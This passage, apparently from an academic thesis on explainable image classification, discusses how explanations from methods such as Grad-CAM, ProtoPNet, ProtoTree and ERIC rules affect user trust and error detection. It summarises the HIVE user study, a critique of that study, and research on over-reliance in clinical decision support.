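Someone who understands an explanation still has to decide whether to accept the network's prediction. Explanations can lead users to trust and accept more predictions without making them better at spotting errors. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 images, and a user accepts 70% of its predictions whether they are right or wrong. The user accepts 63 right predictions and 7 wrong ones. If explanations raise acceptance to 90% for both, the user accepts 81 right predictions and 9 wrong ones.

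*HIVE* (2021) reports results much like this from studies with nearly 1,000 people. It covers ProtoPNet and three other methods:

- Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions that matter to a prediction.
- BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches.
- ProtoTree arranges prototypes like ProtoPNet's in a decision tree.

The explanations led people to trust predictions even when they were wrong. They also didn't differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell which predictions were right. People trusted wrong answers even from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, whose explanations can't disagree with the network, so high fidelity alone doesn't produce the right amount of trust.

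The result for prototypes may partly reflect how the study presented them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* showed the prototypes separately for each class and hid how strongly each one had matched, which the networks use to decide. It also argues that the detailed rating scales are unreliable, because people differ in how they score vague ideas such as similarity. These criticisms of the ratings are fair, but they apply less to the heat maps, which contain no prototypes.

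The length of an explanation can affect trust as well as understanding. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) of systems that help doctors make decisions. Very detailed explanations made users trust the system more but rely on it too much. Short explanations or none prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust. A shorter rule-set might therefore encourage healthy doubt, or make a good system seem less reliable than it is.

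Rules could still help people notice some errors that a heat map would hide. In one of ERIC's misclassified photographs, the rule required "no trees" but the photograph contained some, so a reader could see that a condition was false and question the answer. When ERIC misclassified a forest road as a street, however, both conditions of the rule were true. The reader would have to recognise the forest road without help from the rule, or know that the rule is a poor test for streets, to catch that mistake.
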